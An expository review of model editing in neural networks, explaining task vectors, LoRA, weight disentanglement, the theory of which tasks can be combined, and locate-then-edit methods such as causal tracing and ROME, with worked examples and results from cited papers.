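# Model editing and the separation of task knowledge in fine-tuned networks: when edits stay localised

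## What it means for a change to a network to stay local

Model editing changes what a trained neural network does by altering its weights, the numbers set during training, without training a new network from scratch. The change can be as small as correcting one fact or as large as adding a new skill. Either way, the network also uses the altered weights for everything else it does. For example, after an edit that updates the name of one country's president, the model should still name the right president for a neighbouring country, but it is hard to tell in advance whether it will.

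Locality matters because developers want to use such changes in place of costly retraining, and this depends on the change leaving the rest of the network alone. They want to correct errors, update old facts, and combine networks that different people have trained for different jobs. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives the example of merging a coding model with a Japanese-language model to get one that can code in Japanese. Developers also want to remove private or hazardous knowledge. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) mentions image classifiers that ought to lose the ability to recognise faces or to read personal information in a picture.

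### How a network computes and learns

A network is a function f(x; θ) that maps an input x, such as a sentence or an image, to an output. Here θ is the list of all the network's weights (about eight billion in the language model Llama-3.1-8B). A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Editing a network means replacing θ with a different list of weights.

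Pre-training first sets the weights using a very large body of general data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. This produces the base model, with weights θ0. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples from one task, and the fine-tuned copy is called a specialist. Both stages normally use gradient descent. The training program measures the model's error on some examples and calculates how fast the error would rise if each weight grew slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *LoRA* that full fine-tuning produces a set of changes as large as the model itself, so a developer with ten tasks has to store ten complete models.

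Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu and colleagues, is now a common way to fine-tune. Most of a network's weights are in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W0, with d rows and k columns, and learns a correction BA, so that the layer computes with W0 + BA. B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning would adjust almost 17 million. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA reduced the file needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

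Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a running sum. Each token has a vector, its residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Each layer has two blocks:

- The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several attention heads, and each head gives a weighting to the tokens so far, gathers information from them accordingly and adds the result to the current token's vector.
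- The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix.

Researchers often compare the MLP block to a key-value memory. Each column of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the input vector, and the corresponding row of the second matrix is its value. The better the key matches, the more of the value the block adds to the running sum. This comparison is a large part of why people look for facts in MLP layers. Because later layers read the same running sum, whatever an edit changes in an early layer becomes part of the input to all the later ones.

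### Task vectors and knowledge edits

Suppose fine-tuning on a whole task takes the weights from θ0 to θ*. The difference

τ = θ* − θ0

is the task vector, a term that Ilharco and colleagues coined. It has one entry for each weight in the network. Adding τ to the base model gives back the specialist. Adding ατ, where the merge coefficient α is a number such as 0.4, goes part of the way, and subtracting τ pushes the model away from the task.

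A knowledge edit has a much smaller target, a single fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, use the example of a model edited to act as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The edit should change the answer to every question about the tower's location, however it is worded. It should presumably also change the answer to "which country is the Eiffel Tower in?", but not the location of the Louvre. An edit is therefore local if it changes only the new fact and what that fact implies, and part of the problem is deciding what it implies.

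"Task vector" has a second, unrelated meaning. A language model given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will answer "Yellow", because it picks up the rule from the two examples without any change to its weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that the model encodes what it picks up from the examples in one activation vector, an intermediate result at a middle layer. When they copied this vector into a run without any examples, the model kept around 80–90% of the accuracy it had with the examples. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are giving an existing term a new meaning, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the term in the same way. This kind of vector exists only while the model processes a prompt, whereas τ is a lasting difference between two sets of weights.

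### Three senses of "localised"

People who write about editing use "localised" for at least three properties, and a change can have one of them without the others.

A change is *local in the weights* if few parameters change, so that most entries of τ are zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples is not local. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it leaves only about 5–15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, leaves 70–95% unchanged. But Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found the changed weights scattered through nearly every matrix of the ten models they examined. LoRA trains very few numbers, but its changes are generally not local either, because the product BA generally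 alters every entry of the matrix to which it is added.

A change is *local in effect* if few inputs get new outputs. If D is the set of inputs that the change is for, the condition is

f(x; θ0 + τ) = f(x; θ0) for every x outside D.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) bases its formal definition of task arithmetic, the adding and subtracting of task vectors, on this condition. Benchmarks for knowledge edits call it locality or specificity, and test it on a sample of questions unrelated to the edit. Users care about this property, and the number of weights that changed matters little to them if the answers are right.

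Knowledge is *stored in one place* if it sits in parameters that someone can identify. This is a claim about the model before any editing, and a successful edit is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Wang and Veitch worked with a 7-billion-weight model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they selected the 16 heads whose activations best separated truthful from untruthful answers. They then trained the best possible edit at those heads, which improved the model's answers about as much as unrestricted fine-tuning. But the best edits at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, so the result does not show that the model stores truthfulness in the selected heads. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own. Truthfulness is a broad trait, and a single fact might behave differently, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had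 already raised the same objection for facts. An edit that works at the suspected location does not show that the location was necessary or that it was the best one available.

### Sparse changes with wide effects, and the reverse

Changing fewer weights is not always safer, since changing even one can severely damage a model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give, and it lost its ability to predict ordinary text. Few weights matter this much. In five other models, the same team zeroed the two weights of largest magnitude and saw no measurable effect, so magnitude alone does not show which weights are critical.

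As with deletion, the damage from training depended on which weights changed rather than how many. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 of these "super weights" in the model OLMo-1B, accuracy dropped from about 61% to 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64% (in a single run), and LoRA, which altered every entry of the matrices it adapted, raised it to 67%.

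Fingerprinting, which lets a model's owner recognise stolen copies, is an example of a spread-out change with a narrow effect. The owner fine-tunes the model to give a particular unusual reply to each of a set of secret prompts. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 of these prompt-reply pairs to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's scores on a standard set of benchmarks fell only slightly, even though training could change every weight. Benchmark averages could still miss small changes elsewhere.

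Keeping the change this narrow took several precautions, however. Nasery and colleagues chose replies that were sensible but unlikely under the base model. They also mixed ordinary text into the training data and, after each training step, moved the weights three-quarters of the way back towards the base model. With 1,024 fingerprints, the model scored 61.1 on the benchmarks with all three precautions, and 43.5 with random replies and neither of the other two precautions.

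### The first-order approximation

A little calculus explains how the number of weights that move and the number of outputs that change can come apart so completely. For a small enough change τ,

f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ0).

Here f is one particular output, such as the score the model gives to "Paris" as the next word. The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) lists the output's sensitivity to each weight, which is how much the score would rise per unit increase in that weight for this input. The term τᵀ∇f multiplies each weight's change by the corresponding sensitivity and adds up the products. The linearised model is the network with its outputs replaced by the right-hand side of this formula.

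A simple example network has two weights, and its output has sensitivities (2, 1) to them on input x and (1, 2) on input x′. Changing only the first weight, by 0.2, shifts the output by 0.4 on x and 0.2 on x′. Changing the first weight by 0.2 and the second by −0.1 shifts the output on x by 0.3, but leaves the output on x′ unchanged because the two contributions, 0.2 and −0.2, cancel. The change to both weights therefore affects only x, even though the sparser change affects both inputs. A network with billions of weights has far more ways for contributions to cancel, but it can also have a few weights with enormous sensitivities.

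So, to first order, whether a change stays local depends on the direction of τ relative to the gradients. A comparison by Ilharco and colleagues is consistent with this. Subtracting task vectors from a large image classifier cut its average accuracy on the tasks it was meant to forget from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same size as the task vector in each layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but it reduced accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points.

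If the linear approximation held exactly, the effects of two task vectors would add. On an input x from the first task, the second vector would contribute τ₂ᵀ∇f(x; θ0), whatever the first vector was. Any nonzero contribution is interference, which linearity makes predictable but does not eliminate.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how far the weights move. Crisostomi works out the simplest case, a single step of gradient descent over the whole training set. The task vector is then exactly the negative gradient of the error at θ0 times the step size, and adding the vectors of several tasks gives the same weights as one step of training on all of them together. With further steps, the gradients change because the weights have moved, so the two procedures give different weights, by an amount that depends on the curvature of the error.

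Reports conflict on how well the linear approximation describes real fine-tuning. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured only small approximation errors in language models including Llama-3.1-8B, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linearised version. But Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that linearised versions of fine-tuned image classifiers did clearly worse than the real ones on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for, so the terms that linearisation leaves out contributed to the fine-tuned models' performance.

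There are three main views on how often changes to real networks stay local in effect. The first is that pre-training already keeps tasks apart in the weights, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) objects that this term describes the ideal outcome, not its cause. The second view, from work on knowledge editing, is that single facts are stored in specific places in the network, where researchers can find them and rewrite them by formula. The third is that tasks and facts share weights, so a change meant for one will interfere with others.

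## The view that pre-training keeps tasks apart in the weights

Pre-training may already separate tasks in a network's weights. Fine-tuning on photographs of cars would then move the weights in one direction, fine-tuning on handwritten digits would move them in another, and each change would affect the network's answers only for its own kind of picture. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) describes distinct directions in weight space as corresponding to distinct, task-specific parts of the function that the network computes. If this is right, people can combine fine-tuned models by adding their weight changes together, because the changes don't interfere with each other.

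### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Before this explanation was proposed, Ilharco and colleagues ran experiments mainly with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each possible label, so it can attempt a new task without further training. The team fine-tuned a separate copy for each of eight tasks: recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and scenes, and classifying two sets of satellite images. They then summed the task vectors, multiplied the sum by a single merge coefficient chosen on held-out data, and added the result to the base model.

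They scored each merged model by normalised accuracy, which is its accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of that task's specialist. Merged models averaged 98.9% across all pairs of tasks, and the best model built from all eight vectors reached 91.2%. A single model trained on the data of all eight tasks at once reached 99.4%. One network can therefore perform all eight tasks with almost no loss of accuracy, so most of the merged model's shortfall comes from combining the tasks by addition.

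Addition also worked for text. The team downloaded six versions of the language model T5 that other people had fine-tuned, with no plan to merge them, for tasks ranging from judging film reviews to summarising news. When merged in pairs, the models kept on average 96.7% of the performance of the individual fine-tuned models, though results varied more between pairs than they had for images.

Subtracting a task vector can suppress a behaviour. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number.

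Task vectors also support analogies. To teach CLIP a category for kings without showing it pictures of any, the team computed τ(queen) + τ(man) − τ(woman) and added the result to the model's weights. They gave the new category a placeholder name, so the base model scored zero on it. After the edit, the largest CLIP model they tried recognised every king in a small test set, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only one point.

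Ilharco and colleagues noticed that the vectors of different tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), except for related tasks such as the three that involve reading digits. They speculated that this near-orthogonality was why the vectors could be added with so little interference. But orthogonal task vectors can still interfere. In the earlier two-weight example, where the output on input x has sensitivities (2, 1), the vectors τ₁ = (1, 0) and τ₂ = (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet adding τ₂ shifts that output by 1. The angle between two task vectors is at best a proxy for the angle between τ₂ and the gradients on task 1's inputs.

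### What weight disentanglement requires

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the speculation with a definition. Suppose there are T tasks, and task t has its own set of inputs D_t, with no input in two sets. The network is weight disentangled with respect to these tasks if its output can be written as

f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T) + g₀(x).

The left side is the merged model's output on input x. On the right, g_t is the part that belongs to task t. It depends only on that task's scaled vector and is zero for every input outside D_t. The last term, g₀, gives the output for inputs outside every task. It is zero on the inputs of all T tasks and does not depend on any task vector.

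For any given input, only one term on the right can be non-zero. The merged model must give the same output as a model with only the car vector added when the input is a picture of a car, and the same output as the base model when the picture belongs to none of the tasks. This has to hold over a range of merge coefficients.

The definition concerns interference between tasks, not accuracy. A model is still disentangled if the car vector makes it worse at recognising cars, as long as adding the digit vector doesn't change that effect. The effects don't have to be linear either, so the term g₁ may curve or jump as α₁ grows, provided α₂ does not affect it. Linearity is also not enough to guarantee disentanglement, because linear effects can interfere too.

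Real networks never satisfy the equation exactly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far they miss it. For two tasks, the disentanglement error is

ξ(α₁, α₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ0 + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))].

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of task 1 and task 2. For classifiers, dist is 0 if the two models choose the same label and 1 otherwise, so the error runs from 0 to 2.

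In a hypothetical example, there are ten car pictures and ten digit pictures, and both merge coefficients are 0.4. The model with only 0.4τ₁ and the merged model, which has both vectors, give different labels for one car picture, which contributes 1/10. The model with only 0.4τ₂ and the merged model differ on two digit pictures, which contributes 2/10, so ξ(0.4, 0.4) = 0.3. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so the change on the car picture counts as error even if the merged model corrected a wrong label.

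This makes ξ a cleaner measure of interference than normalised accuracy. When eight vectors are added with a coefficient of 0.4, accuracy can drop because the vectors interfere with one another or because each has shrunk to 40% of the length at which its specialist performed well. Normalised accuracy mixes the two effects, whereas ξ compares the merged model with a single-task model whose vector has shrunk by the same amount.

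But ξ samples only the inputs of the two tasks, and so tests nothing about g₀, the promise that everything else stays the same.

### How closely pre-trained models fit the definition

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed the error ξ for several pairs of tasks on ViT-B/32, the smallest of the three CLIP image models they studied. They varied the coefficients from −3 to 3. The error was very low near the base model and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1, where the tasks interacted strongly. This fits what Ilharco and colleagues had found by trial and error. Their best coefficients for addition mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.5, and task vectors combined less well when the specialists had been trained with a high learning rate (large steps).

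On a pair of texture and scene tasks, the low-error region grew with model size. Larger models also kept more of their accuracy with all eight vectors added, with normalised accuracy of 76.5% for ViT-B/32, 80.0% for ViT-B/16 and 88.8% for ViT-L/14, the largest. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that a model with more weights needs to change each one less to learn a task, so it stays closer to θ0, where the tasks interact least.

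These percentages somewhat overstate what merging achieved, because they include what the base model could already do. On ViT-B/32, average accuracy over the eight tasks was 48.4% before any editing and 71.4% after addition, while specialists of that size average about 90%. Addition therefore achieved a little over half of the improvement from fine-tuning on ViT-B/32, and about 70% of it on ViT-L/14.

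The pattern extends beyond CLIP's vision transformers. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the eight vectors to ConvNeXt, an image model that uses convolutions (small filters that slide across the picture) instead of attention, its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 79.1%, which is 83.6% of specialist performance. They again found a clear region of low error around the base model in T5, using one vector for film reviews and one for science questions.

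The kind of pre-training seems to matter, though. CLIP has an open vocabulary, since any text can serve as a label. The same team also tested a closed-vocabulary ViT-B/16, which had learned to sort ImageNet pictures into a fixed list of categories. It needed a new output layer for each task, and after addition it averaged 54.9%, against 75.5% for the CLIP model of the same size. (The paper gives its normalised accuracy as 52.2%. One of these figures must be wrong, since dividing by an accuracy below 100% can only raise a number, but both are far below CLIP's.) The two models also differ in their training data and output layers, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap. Still, it shows that pre-training can give a network some ability to combine tasks, but far less than CLIP has.

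The evidence is weakest for g₀. Ilharco and colleagues report their specialists' accuracy on ImageNet, which was not one of the eight tasks. For ViT-B/32, fine-tuning on a single task cut it from 63.4% to 48.2% on average, and the traffic-sign specialist fell to 39.1%. At a coefficient of 1, the smallest model therefore does not keep its other behaviour unchanged. Accuracy fell much less for ViT-L/14, from 75.5% to 72.6%. Smaller coefficients also help, since earlier work by Ilharco and other colleagues found that moving only part of the way from the base model to a specialist can preserve accuracy on unrelated tasks. The view is most convincing for large models and small coefficients.

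### Does the separation come from pre-training?

To test whether low interference comes from pre-training or is a general property of large networks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks of the same design that started from random weights. The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks, in per cent.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
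| Pre-trained start, before fine-tuning | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Pre-trained start, all eight vectors added | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Random start, before fine-tuning | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Random start, each specialist on its own task | 48.5 | 40.6 | 18.0 |
| Random start, all eight vectors added | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The random ViT-B/32 networks did learn. Each specialist reached 48.5% on its own task on average, from a start of 5.3%. Adding their vectors together destroyed nearly all of it and left the merged model at 5.5%. The disentanglement error told the same story, with high values for every pair of tasks tested from a random start. (The result for ViT-L/14 carries less weight, because those specialists had learned little to begin with.)

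Pre-training is therefore necessary for task arithmetic in this setting, but the control does not show how it helps. Pre-training might sort tasks into separate directions, or it might mainly bring the network so close to a good solution that a short step is enough, and short steps interfere less whatever their direction. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not compare randomly initialised and pre-trained networks at equal distances from their initial weights, so the table cannot show which explanation is right.

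A second measurement favours real sorting. For two inputs x and x′, the product

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ0)

gives, to first order, how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. This function is the neural tangent kernel. It breaks down into component functions, its eigenfunctions, and a linearised network builds everything it learns out of them. If the components needed for one task are close to zero on the inputs of another, learning the first task leaves the second alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that this is sufficient for task arithmetic in the linearised network. It is not always necessary, because components that do spill over can cancel.

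They then looked for such components in CLIP. Those that represented a satellite-image task were much larger on satellite images than on pictures of cars. A randomly initialised network showed the same pattern, but only weakly. This measurement uses only the gradients at θ0, so the length of the fine-tuning step cannot explain the difference.

### Separate features as a cause

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* explains why pre-training would keep tasks apart in the weights by task-feature specialisation, meaning that the network uses different internal features for different tasks. In a layer with weight matrix W, each column w_k combines the layer's inputs into one number, the activation z_k of feature k. The feature belongs to a task if the network's final output f responds to z_k on that task's inputs, meaning that the average size of ∂f/∂z_k over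 those inputs is above zero. Specialisation holds if no feature belongs to two tasks.

Under the first-order approximation, the tasks therefore do not interfere. The effect of τ₂ on an input x from task 1, τ₂ᵀ∇f(x; θ0), is a sum over features k of the change that τ₂ makes to column w_k times the sensitivity of the output on x to that column.

- If it belongs to task 2, it cannot belong to task 1, so the output on x is not sensitive to it and the second factor is zero.
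- If it does not belong to task 2, fine-tuning on task 2 had no gradient that would move column w_k, so the first factor is zero.

In either case each product is zero, so the sum is zero. If a network uses one set of columns to recognise cars and a separate set to recognise digits, training on digits does not change the columns used for cars.

The proof needs the linear approximation both for the formula of the effect and for the assumption that a feature irrelevant to a task at the start stays irrelevant throughout fine-tuning. If training on digits makes the network use a feature that it already uses for cars, the second bullet fails. This is a real possibility for CLIP, because the linear approximation describes its fine-tuning poorly. According to the paper itself, complete specialisation rarely holds in practice because tasks share features, and it proposes a training penalty called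 OrthoReg to compensate.

It is hard to identify which features belong to which task, so the paper uses an indirect test. It shows that if the inputs to a layer are centred and uncorrelated, specialisation makes the columns for different tasks orthogonal. The angles between columns in CLIP ViT-B/16 peak sharply at 90°, which is consistent with this.

But this is only a clue, as the paper itself says, and perhaps a weaker one than it suggests. Specialisation implies orthogonality, but orthogonality does not imply specialisation. The paper makes a Bayesian argument that seeing the effect should still raise our belief in the cause. Write S for specialisation and O for orthogonality. Since S guarantees O,

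P(S | O) = P(S) / P(O),

which is larger than P(S) whenever P(O) is below 1. How much larger depends on how unusual orthogonality is. If nine networks in ten had orthogonal columns, observing it would raise a 30% belief in specialisation to only 33%.

Near-orthogonality is very common in high dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of this CLIP model, lie within about 2° of a right angle roughly two-thirds of the time. A network with random weights would therefore also show a sharp peak at 90°, yet random networks failed at task arithmetic. The paper avoids this contradiction by limiting its claim to models trained effectively on varied data, but the argument then depends mostly on the training. Moreover, the theory predicts right angles only between columns of different tasks, whereas nearly all of CLIP's columns are close to orthogonal, so the angles cannot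 be used to identify which columns belong to the same task.

### Which tasks can be combined

The work above treats tasks as either separate or not. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study how the outcome of editing depends on the relation between two tasks. Their proofs do not use the linear approximation, but they cover only a very simple network, a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

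The tasks are also simple. Each input is a set of tokens, and each task has a characteristic vector μ. The right answer is "yes" if more tokens equal μ than −μ, and "no" if fewer do. Other tokens don't affect the answer. The number ρ = μ₁ᵀμ₂, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how two tasks are related. Li and colleagues call the tasks aligned if ρ is positive, contradictory if it is negative and irrelevant to each other if it is zero. They study the model θ0 + τ₁ + ατ₂.

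When this network is fine-tuned, its attention head learns to concentrate on the tokens that carry the task's pattern, and a good share of the MLP's weights grow in the direction of μ or −μ. If two tasks have orthogonal patterns, the weights that grew for one hardly respond to the tokens of the other. Otherwise, the tasks help or hinder each other, depending on the sign of ρ.

The first theorem covers addition. For irrelevant or aligned tasks, the merged model has low error on both tasks once α is at least about 1 − ρ. Irrelevant tasks therefore need the second vector at roughly full strength, while closely aligned tasks need little of it because τ₁ already provides most of what the second task requires. For contradictory tasks, no value of α gives low error on both.

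The second theorem covers forgetting, where the aim is to fail at task 2 and keep task 1. For irrelevant tasks, any α of zero or below works, provided it is not so large in magnitude that small side effects add up. For contradictory tasks, a negative α within a certain range works. For aligned tasks, forgetting is possible only if the alignment is not too strong, because removing one skill would also remove the other.

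Li and colleagues tested this on a pre-trained vision transformer, which had to classify red or green digits as odd or even. In the first dataset, colour was correlated with parity. In the second, colour was either unrelated to parity (irrelevant), correlated with it in the same way (aligned), or correlated with it in the opposite way (contradictory). The table gives the accuracy at the best coefficient they found.

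| Relation | Aim | Best α | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Keep both | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
| Irrelevant | Forget task 2 | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | Keep both | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 |
| Aligned | Forget task 2 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | Keep both | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Contradictory | Forget task 2 | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

The results follow the theorems closely. With aligned tasks, the best attempt at forgetting was to leave out the second vector, and the model still scored 90.5% on the task it was supposed to forget. With contradictory tasks, the model scored 5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had not simply forgotten the task. It was still using a rule but applying it the wrong way round, presumably by relying on colour.

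A third theorem covers a task that no specialist has trained on. Suppose the existing tasks have orthogonal patterns, and the new task's pattern overlaps with that of task i by γ_i. The merged model handles the new task if the sums of α_iγ_i and α_iγ_i² both exceed 1 by some margin and no single coefficient α_i is too large. With two specialists that each overlap by 0.6, equal coefficients of about 1.5 are enough. In a test on coloured digits, Li and colleagues reached 91.7% on a new task with coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6, close to the 92.2% from training on it directly. The two specialists alone scored 88.1% and 45.1%. The team found these coefficients by testing many combinations on the new task, so the method still needed some labelled examples of it.

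This theory is in tension with the view that pre-training separates tasks, because its simplified network keeps irrelevant tasks apart even though fine-tuning starts from small random weights. Random vision transformers could not do this. The likely reason is that Li and colleagues assume inputs in which the patterns of irrelevant tasks are already orthogonal, whereas a random vision transformer starts from patches of raw pixels, where nothing distinguishes the evidence for a car model from the evidence for a digit. Perhaps pre-training provides the features, and tasks separate in the weights to the extent that they differ in those features.

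That would also explain the exceptions. Handwritten digits and photographed house numbers are different sets of images, so by the definition of weight disentanglement, adding the vector for one should not change the model's outputs on the other. Yet Ilharco and colleagues note that adding the handwritten-digit vector sometimes improves accuracy on house numbers, which is still interference even though it helps.

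## The view that single facts can be found and rewritten

Work on knowledge editing is based on the claim that a language model recalls each fact through a small, identifiable set of weights, which a formula can rewrite. This claim is more specific than that of weight disentanglement. The methods that rely on it are called locate-then-edit because they first pick a layer and then calculate new weights for it.

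### An MLP layer as a memory

The idea behind these methods comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model, where a key is one neuron's input weights in an MLP block. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The texts for lower-layer keys often shared a last word, while those for upper-layer keys more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

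One such key is too small a unit to hold a fact, though. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined output favoured a word that no single pair favoured. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead treated the block's whole second matrix, W, as the memory. In their version the key k is the full list of neuron activations that enters W, and the value v is the vector that the block adds to the running sum:

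Wk = v.

At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", k identifies the subject and v encodes the information the model has stored about it, including that the tower is in Paris.

Any matrix W can work as a key-value memory. To store many pairs, the keys become the columns of a matrix K and the values the corresponding columns of a matrix V, and W is chosen to minimize the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a memory can only retrieve a property from a subject, not a subject from a property. A model can store "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" separately from "the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", so changing both takes two edits.

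### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They take a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer o is "Seattle", and run the model on it in three ways.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter records every internal state and the probability P(o) of the right answer.
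2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can hardly tell what the subject is. The probability of the right answer falls to P\*(o).
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the state h from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual, and the probability becomes P\*,h(o).

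The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state h are

TE = P(o) − P\*(o) and IE(h) = P\*,h(o) − P\*(o).

If "Seattle" had a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 40% after the restoration, the total effect would be 50 percentage points, and restoring that one state would recover 30 of them.

The team averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. States just before the answer also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from them, but the strong effect in the middle layers, several words earlier, was new.

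To find out whether the MLP or attention blocks were responsible, the team restored what each kind of block had added, one kind at a time. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP blocks' outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the attention blocks. They then restored an early state while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. The early state lost its effect, so it had been working through the later MLP blocks.

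Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, which would justify editing a single layer even though the trace had identified a range of them. Some facts did not fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last one.

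Tracing shows that information about the subject passes through a hidden state, but not that the nearby weights store the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* disputes that the trace is a good guide to where to edit.

### The rank-one edit

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from the same paper, rewrites one fact by changing the weight matrix W in one middle layer. It needs a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer.

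The key is the list of activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several texts in which different random words come before the subject. The value is a vector optimised by gradient descent, with the model's weights held fixed, to make the model answer "Rome" when the vector replaces the MLP block's output at that token. The optimisation also penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

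The remaining problem is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and otherwise stays as faithful as possible to the old pairs:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

Write C = KKᵀ. Up to scale, this matrix is the (uncentred) covariance of the stored keys, and it records which directions they usually point in. The derivation assumes that pre-training left W at the best solution for the old pairs, which means that

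WC = VKᵀ.

With the extra constraint, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives

ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ,

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, which nobody knows:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Putting this into the constraint Ŵk\* = v\* gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank-one" means. It has the same form as a LoRA correction with r = 1.

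Nobody has a full list of a model's stored keys, but the formula needs only C. Meng and colleagues estimated it from the activations for 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The sample's size doesn't affect the scale of the edit, because multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the formula's result. An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

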